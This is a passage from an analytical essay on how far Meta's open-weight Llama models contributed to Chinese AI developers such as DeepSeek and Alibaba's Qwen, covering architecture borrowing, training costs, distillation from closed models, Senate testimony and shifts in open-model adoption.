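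| What the developer can stop | Access to future versions | Access to future versions | Further requests, but not training on answers already collected |

Distillation is much harder to detect when the developer has downloaded the teacher model. Anthropic noticed the distillation campaigns because coordinated accounts sent thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same few skills. A laboratory that uses Llama as its teacher can run the same prompts on its own machines without Meta knowing.

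Detecting a distillation campaign doesn't necessarily stop it. Anthropic caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training, but when Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American government's plans will worry Chinese laboratories much.

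An army's need for secrecy hinders distillation less than it hinders everyday use of a closed model. An analyst can't send secret reports to an American company, but a laboratory can ask the company's model ordinary questions about programming or planning and collect the answers. The laboratory can then train a downloaded model on those answers, move it to a closed network and add the secret material there.

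Withholding Llama's weights might have made this kind of transfer harder in early 2023, but it could not have stopped it. Without Llama, a laboratory that had ChatGPT's answers but no base model of its own would have had to fine-tune BLOOM or wait for ChatGLM. By 2025, it could have used Qwen or DeepSeek.

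## Whether Llama sped up Chinese developers' own progress

By 2025, DeepSeek and Qwen could do most of what Chinese military researchers had earlier tried to do with Llama. If Llama helped the companies behind those models build them sooner, then Meta's release served as a foundation for the models, even though they contain none of Meta's weights. The most useful evidence is in the companies' own papers, which describe what they borrowed more precisely than most politicians and journalists have.

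### The warning to Premier Li Qiang

In March 2024 China's premier, Li Qiang, visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, and saw a presentation on the weaknesses of Chinese AI. State television showed some of the slides. According to the South China Morning Post, they attributed "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" to the fact that most domestic language models were built on Llama.

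The newspaper does not specify whether "built on" referred to Llama's weights or its design. A company that fine-tunes Llama's weights depends on Meta or another supplier for its next base model, while one that trains its own weights using Llama's design needs nothing further from Meta. Later writers have also mixed the two. Meinhardt and colleagues write that many Chinese laboratories at first built on top of Llama "and its architecture", and link as examples to the Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca project, which used Meta's weights, and Yi, which used only the design.

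The word "most" is also less alarming than it sounds, because most of China's language models could have been Llama derivatives even if every leading laboratory had trained its own model from scratch. China had more than 200 language models by then, and a small team could make one from Llama in a few days.

*China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned* (Mendoza, 2024) attributes the warning to researchers at the Beijing Academy, but the slides carried the logo of Zhipu AI, the company behind ChatGLM. Zhipu confirmed that it was present at the visit. It had been working on language models for years before Llama existed. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, its chief scientist, Tang Jie, dates the effort to make machines think to 2019. Because Zhipu had its own base model, it had a good commercial reason to tell the premier that its competitors relied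 on an American one. The claim could still be true, but many readers mistook it for the neutral finding of a state-backed institute.

The remark is evidence that Llama helped Chinese companies and that they depended on it. So many companies would hardly have built on Llama if it had saved them nothing. According to the presentation, China's dozens of incompatible chip designs also made it "very unstable" to train models with 100 billion parameters. Free weights are most attractive to a company that can't count on finishing its own pre-training run, so the trouble with chips probably caused some of the reliance on Llama.

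### DeepSeek's first model

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that the hedge fund High-Flyer set up in 2023. It described its first general language model, which has 67 billion weights, in a January 2024 paper. DeepSeek wrote that the model's detailed design largely follows Llama's. It made the network deeper, with 95 layers compared with 80 in Llama 2 70B, and changed how the learning rate falls during training.

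DeepSeek trained the weights from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. This took about 8 × 10²³ operations, assuming six operations per weight per token, which is more than Meta used to train the largest LLaMA. The AWM fingerprint supports the claim that the 7-billion-weight version was trained from scratch.

DeepSeek therefore took a tested design from Llama and did the expensive training itself. The design may have mattered more to DeepSeek than to an older laboratory, because the company was new. DeepSeek and 01.AI both began with Llama's design, and each had a large, competitive model well under a year after its founding. However, DeepSeek also had High-Flyer's money, engineers and 10,000 A100 chips, which few start-ups could match.

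### How DeepSeek left Llama's design behind

In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the interviewer told DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that most Chinese companies simply copied Llama's architecture. Liang replied that this was reasonable for a company that wanted to launch products quickly, but he estimated that Llama's design was two generations behind the best in the world in training efficiency and running cost. On that view, Llama helped companies start but would have held them back if they had stayed with it.

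DeepSeek's first major change was to use a mixture of experts in the feed-forward step, where a router picks a few small networks, the experts, for each token. Google had built such models years earlier, but DeepSeek divided the experts more finely and kept some of them running for every token so that the rest could specialise. Llama's role in this work was as a benchmark. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) reports that a 16-billion-weight model of this kind matched both Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek's own 7-billion-weight model with about 40 per cent of the computation.

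The second change, multi-head latent attention, came with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. So that the attention step can look back at earlier tokens, a model stores two lists of numbers for each one, called keys and values. In a long conversation these take up a great deal of memory. DeepSeek's method compresses the data *h* for each token into a much shorter list *c* and stores only that:

*c = W₁h*

When the model needs the keys *k* and values *v*, it rebuilds them from *c*:

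*k = W₂c, v = W₃c*

It also stores a few numbers to record the token's position, using the rotary embeddings that Llama uses too. The interviewer put the memory needed at 5 to 13 per cent of what ordinary attention uses. The saving over Llama 2 70B is smaller, because that model's grouped-query attention had already cut the figure to 12.5 per cent. DeepSeek's method gives each part of the attention step its own keys and values, which grouped-query attention does not.

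According to Liang, the idea came from a young researcher who had been studying how attention had evolved, and a team then spent months getting it to work. Anyone studying attention would have looked at Llama, among other models, but its weights could not help the team develop a mechanism that Llama lacked.

DeepSeek-V3 combines both changes and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes a way to keep the experts equally busy. Earlier developers penalised uneven use during training, which made the model somewhat worse. DeepSeek instead slightly raises the scores of underused experts, and lowers those of overused ones, when the router chooses between them. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which it says nobody had shown to work in such a large model.

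V3 does draw on Meta's research. During training, it learns to predict more than one upcoming token at a time, a technique that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits to a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta. Like the long-document method in Yi, this technique came from a research paper and did not depend on released weights.

V3's final training took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and trial runs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates from the model's size and data that training should have taken about 2.5 million chip-hours. The reported figure is therefore about what a full pre-training run would need, and can be explained without a large head start from another developer's weights. Llama 3.1 405B took about eleven times as many chip-hours, and DeepSeek achieved most of that saving by departing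 from Llama's design.

### R1 and the reasoning models

R1, released in January 2025, made DeepSeek famous. The previous September, OpenAI had shown with its o1 model that a model solves harder problems if it learns to reason at length before answering, but it had not published its method. To build R1, DeepSeek started from V3's base model and used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check.

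Its training method, called GRPO, has the model answer the same question 16 times. Each answer earns a reward *r*, and the method compares it with the rest of the group:

*advantage = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards*

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek developed GRPO as a simpler form of PPO, a method OpenAI introduced in 2017. PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will score.

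DeepSeek ran this reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, during which the model produced about 5.3 million answers. The model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. This version, R1-Zero, often mixed languages and its answers were hard to read, so DeepSeek added ordinary fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning to make R1.

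| Model | From Llama | From other published work | From DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM, January 2024 | Most of the design | The parts that Meta had itself borrowed | Weights, data, extra layers, learning-rate schedule |
| DeepSeekMoE and V2, January to May 2024 | A model to compare against | Mixtures of experts, rotary embeddings | Finer and shared experts, latent attention |
| V3, December 2024 | Little beyond parts common to most models | Multi-token prediction, from Meta's researchers | Balancing method, 8-bit training at large scale |
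| R1, January 2025 | Nothing specific | PPO, and o1's example | V3's weights, GRPO |

Llama's direct contribution therefore fell from most of the design to almost nothing in twelve months. Llama could still have helped indirectly, since engineers who trained the first model presumably did better on the second. Liang told the interviewer that the company's lasting advantage was its staff, who "accumulate know-how" as they work. But by 2024 they were gaining that know-how by training DeepSeek's own models.

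### What Qwen took from Llama

Alibaba's reliance on LLaMA is easier to establish because its engineers stated it. In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) write that they adopted LLaMA's approach and modified it. They list five groups of modifications, but most of these features were already in LLaMA, including SwiGLU, RMSNorm and the narrower feed-forward step that 01.AI had also presented as a change. The actual design differences are small. Alibaba added constant terms to part of the attention step and used more precise numbers for the rotary embeddings.

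The team based its vocabulary on one that OpenAI had published for its GPT models, not on Meta's, and added Chinese and other characters and words, for a total of about 152,000 tokens.

The main settings are the same as Meta's, but the results are very different:

| | LLaMA 13B | Llama 2 13B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 5,120 | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Layers | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
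| Training tokens (trillions) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| MMLU score, mostly in English | 47.7 | 55.0 | 66.3 |
| C-Eval score, in Chinese | 31.8 | 41.4 | 72.1 |

Nearly all of Qwen-14B's extra billion or so weights are in its larger vocabulary tables, and the networks are otherwise almost identical. Alibaba's data and training must therefore explain why Qwen scored 11 points higher than Llama 2 13B in English and 31 points higher in Chinese. Some of the gap may come from practice at answering questions, because Bai and colleagues mixed instruction examples into the pre-training text, though they removed any that overlapped closely with the tests.

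Alibaba had also been building large models before Llama. Its researchers published M6, a Chinese model for text and images, in 2021, and Junyang Lin, Chang Zhou and several of their M6 co-authors later worked on Qwen. Alibaba announced its Tongyi Qianwen chatbot on 11 April 2023, less than seven weeks after Meta announced LLaMA. Alibaba could hardly have planned, trained and tested a large model from scratch in that time. Llama more likely influenced the open-weight versions released later that year.

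Later resemblances are less informative. *LLMs4All* (2025) describes Qwen 2's architecture as similar to Llama 3's. But Alibaba released Qwen 2 seven weeks after Meta released Llama 3, and both companies were building on a design their models had shared since 2023. Alibaba drew on DeepSeek's principles for the many small experts in the mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen 3 (2025), according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated).

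### The claim before the US Senate

On 9 April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly director of global public policy at Facebook, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the company's dealings with China. She said Llama had "contributed significantly to Chinese advances in AI technologies like DeepSeek", but gave no evidence for this (Wynn-Williams, 2025).

In the written answers that followed, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, Wynn-Williams (2025) goes much further, stating that DeepSeek's model and Qwen 3 are both "built on Meta's Llama AI model" and would not have been possible without it. The source for the DeepSeek claim is an Amazon article about running "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models". DeepSeek made those by training Llama models on R1's outputs, so they show that DeepSeek improved Llama models with R1, not that it built R1 from Llama. Wynn-Williams adds that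 the Chinese models use about a tenth of Llama's computing power. That is roughly right for V3, but DeepSeek saved so much by using a different design, which counts against the claim that its model was built on Llama.

DeepSeek's January 2024 paper and the first Qwen report, which both acknowledge Llama's design, were better evidence. A witness could have cited them to argue that Llama helped both companies at the start, but they do not come close to showing that the companies' 2025 models would have been impossible without it.

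Wynn-Williams had no inside knowledge of the matter either. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025) dates Wynn-Williams's departure from the company to 2017, six years before LLaMA. The testimony is more relevant to the briefings on AI and data centres that the company allegedly gave Chinese officials from 2015. If those briefings took place as described, they may have passed on know-how, but not through Llama.

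Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", according to CBS News' *Meta whistleblower tells senators Facebook worked "hand in glove" with Chinese government*. That was a general denial, and the rest of the statement was about whether Meta operates services in China. CBS News also quotes Meta's 2024 remark about an "outdated" model, but Meta was replying to reports on ChatBIT and didn't address DeepSeek.

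### How much time Llama could have saved

DeepSeek and Alibaba acknowledge Llama's design without estimating what it saved them. A rough calculation suggests that the saving in computing was small. Suppose a laboratory without Llama had tried 20 designs, training a network with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens for each. Together the trials would take

*20 × 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations,*

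about 1 per cent of the 2.5 × 10²³ that went into pre-training Qwen-14B. At the speed Meta got from its A100s, the trials would need some 4,200 chip-hours, or less than three days on 64 chips.

Small trials don't always reveal what will go wrong in a large network, so Llama probably helped more by showing that the whole combination worked at 65 billion weights. That could spare a company a failed run that wasted weeks and millions of dollars. But developers of other large models had published their designs too, and a cautious team could have copied one of those. The time DeepSeek needed for latent attention suggests that inventing a new part takes months, and choosing among published ones should be quicker. In 2023, a company that trained its own weights could plausibly have saved weeks to a few months, but not years, by using Llama's design.

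Developers who used Meta's weights saved far more than the strongest Chinese laboratories, which benefited less from Llama. But those developers mostly made chatbots and research projects, and few went on to build leading models.

### Other explanations for Chinese progress

Skilled people explain more of DeepSeek's progress after 2023 than Llama does. Liang said the V2 team included no one who had returned from abroad and consisted mostly of recent graduates and doctoral students from leading universities. Meinhardt and colleagues credit years of government spending on education and research with creating this supply of engineers. Llama's design would have been of little use to DeepSeek without these engineers, who soon improved on it.

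Published research would also have reached China without Llama's weights. DeepSeek's papers draw on work from Google, OpenAI, Meta and other Chinese companies. In an interview translated by CSET, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo says R1 was not an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1" but development "from 1 to 100" at unprecedented speed. That development built on the whole field's published work, of which Llama was one part.

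The chip shortage explains the direction of Chinese work better than its speed. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was export bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Liang estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result, because weaker designs and training methods doubled the requirement and weaker data doubled it again. Scarce chips gave DeepSeek a strong reason to close that gap. The shortage has continued. According to leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang expected America to keep its lead in capability for now. The minutes also record that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its chips and that the company could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

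Distillation from closed American models is the hardest explanation to assess. DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned indirectly from those models. If the US security agencies are right that DeepSeek also distilled closed models deliberately, those models contributed more to DeepSeek in 2024 than Llama did.

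These explanations work together, so it makes little sense to give each a percentage, but they apply to different periods. Llama mattered most in 2023, when Chinese companies were choosing their first designs. The advances that made DeepSeek competitive with the best American models came in 2024 and January 2025. They depended on DeepSeek's own engineers, published research and possibly outputs from closed models.

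### What came back to Meta and to American developers

Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models distilled from it. Four were built on Qwen models and two on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For the Llama versions, Meta had paid for the pre-training, and DeepSeek supplied the examples of reasoning. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the 70-billion-parameter Llama version outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on programming and mathematics. The paper also notes that small models learned more from R1's examples than from the same reinforcement learning.

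American companies could use these models immediately. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supports both Llama versions on its Bedrock service, so its customers can run a model that an American company pre-trained and a Chinese company then trained to reason.

Meta also studied DeepSeek's work, and Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that the company hoped to put some of DeepSeek's advances into its own systems. Llama 4, released that April, was the first Llama with a mixture-of-experts design. The timing would fit borrowing from DeepSeek, but the design could equally have come from Google's earlier models. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta was using Alibaba's Qwen, along with open models from Google and OpenAI, to help train a new model. If so, Meta was learning from the outputs of Alibaba, which had begun with Meta's design in 2023.

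Other American businesses use Chinese models in their products. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service assistant. Meinhardt and colleagues say this kind of adoption is widespread among large technology companies and start-ups.

Counts from Hugging Face show the same change. Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8 per cent. The shift was larger among new derivatives, 63 per cent of which were built on Chinese models in September 2025. By then, more developers were building on Alibaba's models than on those of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined.

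Such counts give a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as a product with a million users, and they miss everything that companies keep private. Sorting derivatives by base model also hides mixed origins. DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight Llama version counts as American, even though a Chinese company made it and its reasoning came from R1.

Whether Meta benefited from releasing Llama's weights openly depends on what it wanted. If it wanted outside developers to produce better models and cheaper methods, it got them, including an improved version of its own 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek paid to make. Everyone else got them too, including Meta's competitors and the PLA. If Meta wanted Llama to be the standard that other developers build on, Llama had lost that position to Qwen by late 2025.

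Releasing Llama was probably not the main reason for the loss of the American lead. Derivatives of Chinese models overtook derivatives of American models in early 2025, just after DeepSeek released V3 and R1. By December, 22 models from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers. By then the Chinese laboratories were often releasing strong models under permissive licences, while Meta had released no large open model since April.
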